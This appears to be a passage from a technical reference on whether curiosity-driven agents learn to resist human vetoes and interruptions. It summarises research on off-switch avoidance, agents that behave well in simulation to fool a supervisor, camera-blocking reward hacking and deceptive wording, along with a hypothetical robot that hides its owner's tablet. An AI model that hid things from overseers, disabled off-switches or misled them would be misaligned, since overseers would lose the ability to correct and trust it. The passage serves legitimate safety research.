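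The extension to a curious scientist is the weakest part, because it treats empowerment and curiosity as nearly the same drive. Salge and colleagues call them complementary, since an agent with high empowerment in a poorly understood world has no reason to explore it, whereas a curious agent does.

### Agents that use their options

Rubén Moreno-Bote and his colleagues reward agents for using a variety of options instead of merely having them. According to the maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) set out in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, an agent should spread itself over as many future paths of actions and states as it can. The value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

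$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right].$$

The entropy $H(A \mid s_t)$ is high when the agent chooses evenly among many actions, and $H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)$ is high when an action has many possible results. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts.

In a terminal state, both entropies stay at zero, so the state's value is zero. Entropy is never negative in these models, so no state can be worth less, which is why occupancy agents avoid death without a survival reward. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) uses the same rule for agents that cannot see everything relevant, and sets the value of running out of energy to zero whatever the agent believes.

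When $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and the world is deterministic, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')}$, where $s'$ is the state that follows, rather than always taking the most valuable action. To see what this implies for vetoes, suppose the robot can either hide the tablet and face ten goals or leave it and face eight, and every goal is a dead end. The states that follow are worth $\ln 10$ and $\ln 8$. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the odds are about ten to eight, so the robot hides the tablet about 56 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

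If the robot can return to the hub after every goal, the same small advantage recurs each time. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the ten-goal hub is then worth about 11 more than the eight-goal hub, and the robot leaves the tablet alone less than once in 10,000 choices. The vetoes reduce its return by about 10 per cent, the same share as under empowerment. Unlike a count bonus, this reward does not shrink with repeated visits. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that novelty and prediction-error rewards depend on the agent's experience, while an occupancy agent seeks the same states however often it has visited them.

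In one simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent rewarded for varied behaviour manipulates another agent. A mouse shares a grid with a cat that tends to chase it, and it has to get past the cat to reach food. It receives no reward for food or for staying alive. The mouse often provokes the cat into chasing it around an obstacle, which leaves the food unguarded. It runs in both directions almost equally, whereas a mouse rewarded only for survival went clockwise in 90 per cent of its circuits. The simulation suggests that a reward for varied behaviour can be enough to produce a strategy for getting past an agent that reacts. But the researchers computed the policy from a complete model of the cat's behaviour, so the mouse didn't have to discover how the cat would respond. A robot would need a comparable model of its owner to get around them in the same way.

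Another simulation gives a less worrying result. An agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With $\beta = 0$, the fence was open about half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the agent gave up some variety in its own actions to keep the fence open almost always, because the pet's wandering added to the variety of states. A robot with a large $\beta$ could similarly gain from an owner who behaves unpredictably, including one who sometimes says no.

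Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared occupancy and empowerment in a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The occupancy agent travelled between the corners about 13 times per thousand steps, becoming more cautious when its energy ran low. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, which was not far enough to see the other corner, and stayed near one food source. A rule against visiting the far corner would have cut off a large part of the occupancy agent's range without restricting the empowerment agent.

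### Knowledge-seeking agents

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a theoretical agent whose utility depends on how many possibilities it has ruled out. It starts with a probability for every environment that a program could produce. If $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of the environments that still fit its history $h$, its utility is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h),$$

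and it plans to make this as high as possible at a point $m$ steps in the future.

Ring and Orseau give the knowledge-seeking agent and three others a "delusion box", which lets each agent replace its observations with any it chooses. An agent that maximises a reward signal sets the signal to its maximum. An agent rewarded for correct predictions feeds itself something predictable. The knowledge seeker gains little from the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has made up.

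For example, suppose there are eight equally likely environments and four of them contain a delusion box. By using the box, the agent can learn that it has one, which raises its utility from $-1$ to $-1/2$. It cannot use invented data to tell the four remaining environments apart. By observing the real world, it could rule out all but one and reach $-1/8$. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal version of the agent, which knows its environment, would not consistently use the box. They argue for this but do not prove it.

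A knowledge-seeking agent still has a reason to keep running. Ring and Orseau argue that it must prevent the environment from modifying its code so that it can keep choosing informative actions. They distinguish this from a drive merely to survive. A reward maximiser with a delusion box can get everything it wants by protecting itself, but a knowledge seeker gains nothing from staying intact unless it keeps learning.

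We infer that an agent rewarded for knowledge would respond to a veto much as a learning-progress agent would, except that it counts only what it can learn within $m$ steps. The veto itself may also teach it something about its owner. The agent would have no reason to fake an approval on its own screen, because that would teach it nothing. It could still have a reason to deceive its owner, since hiding the tablet from them could let it find out what the kettle does.

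Unlike an agent rewarded for learning progress, Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent should be attracted to a noisy television, just as an agent rewarded for prediction error is. Their environments are deterministic programs, so each burst of static gives the agent knowledge by ruling out the programs that would have produced different static.

### When curiosity resembles empowerment

Curiosity is most like empowerment when an agent has a long time left and doesn't know which goals it will later need. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures both empowerment and uncertainty about goals in bits. If $N$ goals are equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 N$ bits. With ten equally likely goals, an agent has 3.32 bits of uncertainty, and the hub gives it exactly enough control to reach whichever goal comes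 up. A curious robot at the start of a long training run is in a similar position, because any of the ten might be the one it can learn from.

Exploration can also increase empowerment as a by-product. *Active Inference* reports that an agent's subjective empowerment rises as it explores to improve its beliefs, even though empowerment is not part of its objective. For example, a curious robot that learns how drawers work can do more with them afterwards. But it was rewarded for learning, so it loses no reward if its owner later locks the drawers.

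Novelty and empowerment rewards also differ when seeing something new means giving up control. A novelty seeker would go through a one-way door into an unfamiliar cupboard, but an empowerment maximiser that understood the consequences would not. The arguments from empowerment and path occupancy therefore apply to novelty and learning progress only while the agent could still learn something from the closed options and has time to do so. The argument from knowledge-seeking applies more directly to learning progress, apart from the problem with noise.

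Designers can remove that limit by combining the rewards. Suppose the robot has 500 steps left, so that two vetoes don't reduce its learning progress, and its designer adds a bonus of 0.001 per step for each bit of choice among its goals. The vetoes now reduce its total reward by 0.16. Hiding the tablet would take 20 steps and lose the robot 0.2 in reward from practice, so it is still better off leaving the tablet alone. If the designer doubles the bonus, hiding the tablet recovers about 0.31 over the remaining 480 steps, which is more than the 0.2 lost.

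## Can an agent resist an approval process that its learning rule ignores?

Option value, the power-seeking theorems and empowerment all concern what an agent would gain from fewer vetoes. The best objection to these arguments is that many curious agents learn by rules that never connect an action with the approvals that follow it. Such an agent could not learn to resist vetoes, however much reward the vetoes removed.

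*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports the engineer Eric Drexler's related argument that even a very capable AI need not be an agent that plans to achieve a goal. The review adds that doing without long-term planners may avoid some safety concerns. It also reports Nick Bostrom and Gwern Branwen's worry that people will find it too tempting to give specialised tools more general abilities. That worry is about what people will build, so it doesn't show whether a myopic agent would be safe. Clark, too, exempts myopic agents from the veto discount. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives the most precise support for the reply, proving that some common algorithms do not maximise reward when an overseer overrides their actions.

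### Three meanings of "short-sighted"

People who call an agent short-sighted may mean any of three things, and an agent can have one of these properties without the others.

One is that the goal selector scores each goal only by the expected progress from the next stretch of practice, ignoring how the choice affects later choices. In the inequality for hiding the tablet, this means $H = 0$. The selectors in CURIOUS and MAGELLAN work roughly like this.

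Another is that training credits the policy only within an episode, which for an autotelic agent is usually one attempt at a goal. The return then excludes rewards after the attempt, like the episodic returns described earlier. The owner vetoes goals between attempts, so the policy gets no credit for preventing the next veto. It can still learn to pursue delayed rewards within the attempt.

In the remaining case, the update rule leaves interventions out of its value estimates. The learner may account for rewards hundreds of steps away, but it estimates them as if nobody would ever override it.

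These properties prevent resistance to different interventions. Limiting credit to one episode keeps the policy from learning to prevent vetoes between attempts. The policy could still learn to prevent a safety controller from stopping it partway through an attempt, because the lost reward falls within the episode. An update rule that leaves out interventions could prevent both kinds of resistance, even in a learner with a long time horizon.

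### A selector with three goals

Suppose the household robot's selector expects progress of 0.30 from a session of goal A (pouring from the kettle), 0.20 from goal B (stacking cups) and 0.05 from goal C (opening a drawer). It proposes A, the owner refuses, and the robot practises B instead. The veto has reduced its reward by 0.10, so the robot is under instrumental pressure.

After the session, the selector updates its estimate for B according to how the stacking went. The policy updates on the reward it received for each cup that stayed on the stack. Neither update depends on anything the robot did to influence its owner, so neither makes such behaviour more likely.

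This remains true even if one of the robot's goals is to put the tablet behind the bread bin. The robot may practise this for a while because it is making progress. If the owner then forgets to check the tablet, the robot can practise pouring and earns an extra 0.10 per session, but the selector adds this gain to its record for pouring. Once the robot has mastered hiding the tablet, its estimated progress on that goal falls to zero and the selector stops choosing it, however many approvals the hiding brought. An empowerment bonus would be an exception, because it could rise as soon as the tablet was out of sight.

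Suppose the software records each veto of A as zero progress and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new result. The estimate for A falls from 0.30 to 0.24 after one veto and to 0.19 after two. If the estimate for B is still 0.20, the selector proposes B after the second veto. The owner has fewer goals to refuse, but an agent that drops a forbidden goal is adapting to the veto rather than resisting it.

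A selector that draws goals in proportion to their estimated progress adapts more gradually. At first, it proposes A 55 per cent of the time. Once its estimate for A reaches zero, it proposes B 80 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. If it also makes a fifth of its choices at random, as MAGELLAN eventually does, it still proposes A about 7 per cent of the time, so it can detect whether the owner has changed her mind.

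If the software records nothing, the estimate for A stays at 0.30, and a selector that always picks the highest estimate will propose pouring before every session. The owner could mistake the repeated proposals for resistance, but they do not make her refuse less often unless she tires of refusing. Her tiring is one of several ways the reply can fail.

### Safe interruptibility

The selector in this example ignores the future. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that plans ahead but acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work earns an average of 0.5, so the robot has a reason to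 stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour and not as an event in its environment. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the operator makes it do instead, such as stepping back from a cliff, the agent follows

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

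Here $I(s)$ is the probability that the operator's rule calls for an interruption in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy $\pi$ still approaches the best policy for a world without further interruptions, so it should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them.

The factor $\theta$ has to stay below 1 during learning, because the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and an interruption that always worked could prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong let $\theta$ rise towards 1 over time, for example with the schedule $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$ and natural logarithms, 7 per cent of interruptions would still fail after a million steps.

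"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible in finite environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, is not, but a small change makes it so. The paper also proves a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. It presents this result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers expected reward.

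### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns the problem into a small game. An agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for every step. One tile on the way has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent there, still losing 1 point per step, until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable this interruption by taking a longer route over a button.

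According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if nothing stops the agent. The route over the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An agent that gets stopped loses 100 in total, so the direct route earns on average

$$0.5 \times 42 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -29.$$

Pressing the button raises the agent's expected return by 67 if its value estimates include interruptions, and lowers it by 4 if they don't.

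Langlois and Everitt's model makes this difference precise. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent carries out whatever action its policy selects. In their version, it carries out an action drawn from

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which can depend on the state and on the agent's entire policy. The model covers a safety controller that replaces a dangerous movement, a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting the agent proceed, and a damaged motor that produces the wrong movement.

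An agent can avoid such modifications in two ways. It can influence the state of its environment, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch. Or it can shape its policy so that the overseer has no reason to step in, such as by choosing actions that don't trigger a block or making its network look easy to interpret when it isn't. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to block some of its actions.

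### What the update uses

Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the return $Q(s,a)$ after the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of an action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, but they differ in which $a'$ they use. Langlois and Everitt split Sarsa into two versions, because "the next action" can mean the one the policy selected or the one the agent carried out. They also tested evolution strategies, which make small changes to a whole policy and keep those that raise its total return.

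| Learning rule | Target | Next action used in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | The one with the highest estimate |
| Virtual Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$ | One drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$ | The one the agent carries out, after any modification |
| Evolution strategies | Total return of the whole policy | None |

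On the interruption tile, the best action is to keep walking. Half the time nothing stops the agent, so it learns an accurate value for that action. Q-learning uses this value in the target for stepping onto the tile, so it values the direct route at 42. When the overseer does stop the agent, the software records the bad result under the action the overseer imposed, which leaves the estimate for walking on unchanged. Virtual Sarsa reaches nearly the same values because the agent's own policy would also keep walking.

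Empirical Sarsa bases its estimates on the action the agent actually took next. Half the time that action was to stand still, so the estimate for the direct route falls towards −29. Evolution strategies compare total returns, including those from interrupted episodes.

The experiments matched this analysis. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while agents trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Each algorithm's final policies agreed across all training runs, though some virtual Sarsa runs alternated between the two strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate.

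They also prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions. The proofs assume that the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state and carries out each of those actions infinitely often.

An agent's behavior in the off-switch game depends on whether the overseer's changes enter its value estimates. Leike and colleagues had explained similar results by the difference between on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy algorithms, which can learn the value of a different one. That difference doesn't account for virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm.

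### A supervisor who simulates the agent

In a second experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave the agent a chance to deceive its supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either place it can complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. In 10 per cent of cases, the environment sends the agent to the place it didn't choose, so that it experiences both.

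Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, which gives it a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each algorithm produced the same policy in every run. The average rewards below are calculated from these payoffs, and the last row shows the behaviour the supervisor wants.

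| Learning rule | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| None | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents kept trying to exploit the flaw in reality and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa's estimates included the abort that would follow if the agent entered reality, so the agent steered the state by staying in simulation, where nobody checked. But empirical Sarsa does not account for how the supervisor will change the current action, so the agent still tried to exploit the flaw whenever it ended up in reality.

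Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in simulation so that the supervisor lets it exploit the reward's flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this way of shaping the policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until it no longer needs to. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four algorithms despite their low rewards, because these agents make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

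### From modified actions to vetoed goals

None of these experiments involved a veto on a goal, so applying them to vetoes is this reference's own extension. A selector's actions are its choices of goal. If it chooses goal A and the owner makes the robot practise goal B instead, the owner has modified the selector's action in Langlois and Everitt's sense.

Suppose the robot has a far-sighted selector trained by Q-learning. For simplicity, let A always yield progress of 0.30 and B 0.20. The owner usually refuses A while the tablet is in sight and never refuses it while the tablet is hidden. Hiding the tablet takes one session, which yields no progress.

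If the software records the goal the robot actually practised, the selector learns from the few approved sessions that A yields 0.30 even while the tablet is in sight. Hiding the tablet would then use up a session for no estimated gain, so the selector leaves it alone even with a discount factor close to 1, although it loses 0.10 at nearly every session.

If the software instead records the goal that the selector proposed, a refused proposal of A goes down as a session of A that yielded only 0.20. The veto has become part of the environment. If the owner refuses nearly every time, A is worth about 0.20 with the tablet in sight and 0.30 with it hidden, so hiding it pays when

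$$\gamma \times 0.30 > 0.20,$$

which means a discount factor above about two-thirds per session. Two selectors with the same reward and the same algorithm can therefore differ in whether they learn to hide the tablet, just because their software records vetoes differently. A one-step selector would leave the tablet alone in either case.

The owner also has to approve A occasionally. If she never does while the tablet is in sight, the selector gets no data about A in that situation. Its estimate stays at the programmer's initial value, perhaps zero, so hiding the tablet can look like the only way to gain 0.30. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem for interruptions by keeping $\theta$ below 1, but few owners would approve a dangerous goal now and then just to keep the estimates accurate.

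### Agents trained by policy gradient

Many curiosity-driven agents learn by policy gradient, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, each update changes the policy in the direction

$$G_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which makes an action more likely the higher the return that followed it. This return comes from what actually happened, including any interruptions, so an action that leads to an interruption should become less likely. Pathak and colleagues used a policy-gradient algorithm called A3C for their Mario player, and Burda and colleagues used another, called PPO, for their large-scale study.

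The best evidence about such methods comes from A2C, a close relative of A3C. Leike and colleagues trained it on the off-switch game along with Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning that uses neural networks. According to DeepMind's (2017) summary, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow went straight to the goal. Both agents got a task reward, not a curiosity reward, but we infer that a curious agent trained by A3C or PPO would also learn to prevent interruptions that kept it from something new, if it could find a way.

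This is a reasonable guess, but there is little evidence for it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could be made safely interruptible. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models by policy gradient on four of these games but tested the off switch only on models without such training.

Langlois and Everitt also found that REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four algorithms they tested. They gave each algorithm three levers worth 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that tended to pull whichever lever the policy favoured least. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their weight on the best lever and averaged a reward of −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to put only 2 per cent of the weight on that lever and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its weight almost equally between the two better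 levers and averaged −0.54, so it didn't ignore the modification as Q-learning does, but it didn't maximise the reward it received either. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

An algorithm related to Q-learning doesn't guarantee protection either. Leike and colleagues turned off Rainbow's multi-step targets, which add up the rewards from several real steps before using an estimate. They did this after finding that three-step targets make the agent partly on-policy. Through the same mechanism, rewards lost to an interruption could affect a standard Rainbow agent's estimates.

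For an autotelic agent, this matters mainly during an attempt. A policy trained by policy gradient may learn to avoid a safety controller that keeps stopping it, but if its return ends with the attempt, it gets no credit for preventing the next veto. CURIOUS trains its policy with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm whose target, like virtual Sarsa's, uses the policy's own next action, so its policy should also ignore a safety controller, provided the software records the movements the arm actually made. The reply is therefore strongest for an agent with a one-step selector and a policy that learns only within each attempt. It is weaker for agents like Burda and colleagues' explorers in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which had no separate selector and whose novelty returns continued from one game into the next.

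### The whisky test

A learner that ignores interventions also ignores some kinds of damage to itself. Leike and colleagues tested this with a game in which the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to gold. The agent gets a reward of 50 for the gold and 5 for the whisky, but after drinking, it moves at random most of the time. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* reports a return of 44 for an agent that walks around the flask and about 1 for one that drinks.

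If the agent could still walk straight after drinking, it would reach the gold in four steps and earn 51. Q-learning estimates the route's value as if this were true, because its target uses the best next action rather than the random one the agent will probably take. In Langlois and Everitt's smaller version of the game, agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. Each algorithm therefore gave the desired result in only one of the two games. Leike and colleagues found the same contrast within Rainbow, which drank the whisky with its usual update and avoided it with Sarsa's.

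The household robot could have the same problem. Suppose practising with a heavy iron pan damages its wrist, so that many of its later movements go wrong. A policy trained by Q-learning on the movements the robot actually made would estimate the value of lifting the pan as though the wrist still worked. A one-step selector would also choose the pan if it expected progress of 0.30 today from the pan and 0.20 from the cups, even if the damage prevented all later progress. With absolute learning progress, the skills ruined by the damage could even seem worth practising.

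Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the desired behaviour in both games by recording the two kinds of modification differently. The software would record the action the agent carried out when an overseer steps in, and the action the policy selected when damage interferes. Q-learning would then ignore the overseer and learn to avoid the whisky. But this works only if the effect of the damage depends solely on the current state and the action the policy selected. The designer also has to know in advance which modifications come from damage and which come from someone pressing a button.

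## When does a short-sighted learner still come to work against vetoes?

A robot with a one-step selector gets no credit for hiding its owner's tablet, so its own updates never make it hide the tablet more often. But engineers may also train many copies and keep the best, reward the robot only for goals that its owner approves, or lengthen its horizon to make it more capable. Any of these can restore a condition for resistance that the short horizon had removed.

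### A game against one's own past

The main evidence about selecting among copies comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict, instead of by predicting clicks better.

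Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the learner's score, "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. This reference calls a present incentive to make vetoes rarer "instrumental pressure", and calls pursuing that incentive "resistance".

Two small tests check whether a learner that should be short-sighted really is. In one, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that action and its previous one, which it cannot see.

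| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Hiding the tablet is like cooperating because it lowers reward now and raises it later. The agent learns by REINFORCE with $\gamma = 0$, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

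The other test uses a forecaster that predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it later.

Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning in which an outer loop tunes many learners running in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the outer loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed both tests, although the reward and the inner learning rule had not changed.

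### Why the outer loop changed the result

Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than the inner learner does. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over the interval. The agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as this explanation predicts.

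But population-based training also produced cooperation at an interval of one step. The other explanation is that a learner's current behaviour is correlated with its past behaviour. Suppose five learners are all cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 and the outer loop copies it, but at the next step it earns −0.5 and becomes a candidate for replacement. Learners that keep cooperating earn 0, so selecting on a single step's reward can still preserve them.

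This correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ on 30 agents. They gave the agents an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started them as though they had just cooperated. Ten of the 30 came to cooperate most of the time. Without this setup the agents always learned to defect, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is common.

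It also shows a limit of the earlier proofs that Q-learning ignores interruptions. Those proofs assume that the agent can see which state it is in, but here the agent can't see its last action. They also wouldn't cover a selector that doesn't observe whether the tablet is hidden.

### Rotating the learners

To counter the effect, Krueger and colleagues used context swapping, in which each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit goes to the next learner to use that copy. Cooperators therefore score worse than defectors, and the outer loop stops favouring them. Swapping brought cooperation close to its usual low level in most cases, though with ten learners and an interval of one step it still reached as much as 20 per cent.

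In a simulated news recommender, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in readers' interests caused by population-based training. In this simulation, showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and people who like what they see use the service more. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. At accuracies above 60 per cent, a recommender trained this way also caused more change than an ordinary one of the same accuracy. Context swapping probably failed because the copies diverged and came to need different recommendations.

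There appears to be no direct replication of these tests. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) uses the term for a model that summarises its own earlier summaries, but does not systematically measure how severe the shift was. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes a related theoretical result by Perdomo and colleagues. If engineers keep retraining a model on data that its previous version influenced, then under certain conditions it settles into a stable state, which may not be the best one once the model's influence on the data is counted. This supports the view that repeated short-sighted learning does not, by itself, exploit all of a model's influence.

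### An outer loop around the goal selector

Krueger and colleagues did not study vetoes. To apply their result, suppose a company trains 20 household robots in simulation. As in the earlier practice-budget example, each robot has ten equal goals, two of which are vetoed. Every robot has a one-step selector, but in four of them a fixed setting makes the selector start by tidying the counter. Tidying takes 20 steps, earns no learning progress and leaves the tablet behind the bread bin, where the owner does not see it and so refuses nothing.

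In a run of 1,000 steps, the four tidy robots each gain 9.8 goals' worth of competence and the others gain 8. If the company replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth after each run, the number of tidy robots rises from 4 to 20 in four rounds. Every robot then hides the tablet, although no selector has ever given tidying credit for the approvals that followed. Evolution strategies disabled the off switch through much the same kind of selection. In runs of 500 steps, the tidy robots gain 4.8 and the others gain 5, so the company replaces all four tidy robots after the first run.

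The outer loop restores the third condition, that the learning rule credits an action with the later gain, though it credits the setting that produced the action rather than the action itself. Average competence at the end of training, which Gaven and colleagues would ideally maximize, would be a natural score for such a loop and would have the same effect.

An engineer who tries several settings by hand and keeps the best robot is also running an outer loop, but a weaker one than population-based training. Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, many times in one run.

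Researchers could detect this by running the decoy-tablet experiment proposed earlier with and without the outer loop. If the loop is responsible, robots should come to favour the real tablet only when the loop is present and the runs are long. Moving the robots between kitchens after every session should then reduce the difference, as long as the kitchens remain similar.

### When approval comes before the reward

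So far, hiding the tablet has increased reward only in later sessions. But if a robot earns reward only for approved goals, anything that makes approval more likely increases its expected reward immediately.

Suppose the selector also writes the description that appears on the tablet. Pouring from the kettle yields progress of 0.30. If the robot describes the goal as "pour boiling water from the kettle", the owner approves it 40 per cent of the time. If it writes "practise with kitchen containers", she approves it 90 per cent of the time. When a refusal earns nothing, the expected rewards are

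$$0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.27.$$

A one-step learner that tries both descriptions will come to prefer the vague one. It doesn't need to know that the owner exists. If $p$ is the probability that it writes the vague description, REINFORCE changes the log-odds of doing so by an average of

$$\alpha\, p(1-p)(0.27 - 0.12)$$

per proposal, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This is positive whenever the robot still uses both descriptions.

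Deleting refused proposals from the training data wouldn't help in this simple version of REINFORCE, because a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged anyway. Imitation learning also favours vague descriptions. If the robot starts with equal numbers of full and vague descriptions and repeatedly retrains to imitate the approved ones, the vague share rises to 69 per cent after one round, 84 after two and 92 after three. Penalising refusals increases the pressure towards vagueness. A penalty of 0.1 changes the expected rewards to 0.06 for full descriptions and 0.26 for vague ones, which widens the gap from 0.15 to 0.20.

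However, a selector that averages progress only over approved sessions would estimate 0.30 for both descriptions, so it would not favor the vague one. As with Q-learning and the hidden tablet, the result depends on how the software records a refusal.

The choice of wording meets the second of the four conditions because it gives the robot an action that makes vetoes less likely. The immediate reward meets the third, even for a learner with $\gamma = 0$. The earlier inequality left out this gain because it counted only later proposals. Vague wording counts as resistance because the owner approves kettle practice that she would often refuse if she understood it.

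### Experiments with learned approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied a training method that combines short-sighted learning with far-sighted approval. The agent maximises

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is its immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through a series of actions that its designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but that it does have an incentive to control its current approval. For example, it could gain by making a person wrongly believe that an action will turn out well. This is the incentive behind the vague description.

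In one of their experiments, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then score twice. In the released results, analysed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did this in 91.5 per cent of cases. An agent trained with MONA and exact approval never did, and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

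Heath then replaced the exact approval with a model that had to learn what to approve. In the best run, the agent still never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. They may not have learned enough to exploit the approval model, so the result is weak evidence about whether longer training would be safe.

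Language models provide more direct evidence that rewarding approval affects wording. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared small Llama models, acting as shopping assistants, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When one model had no information about a feature the shopper wanted, it claimed the product had it in 20.9 per cent of cases before training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. Vague qualifiers became 27 per cent more frequent, and true but misleading statements 58 per cent more frequent.

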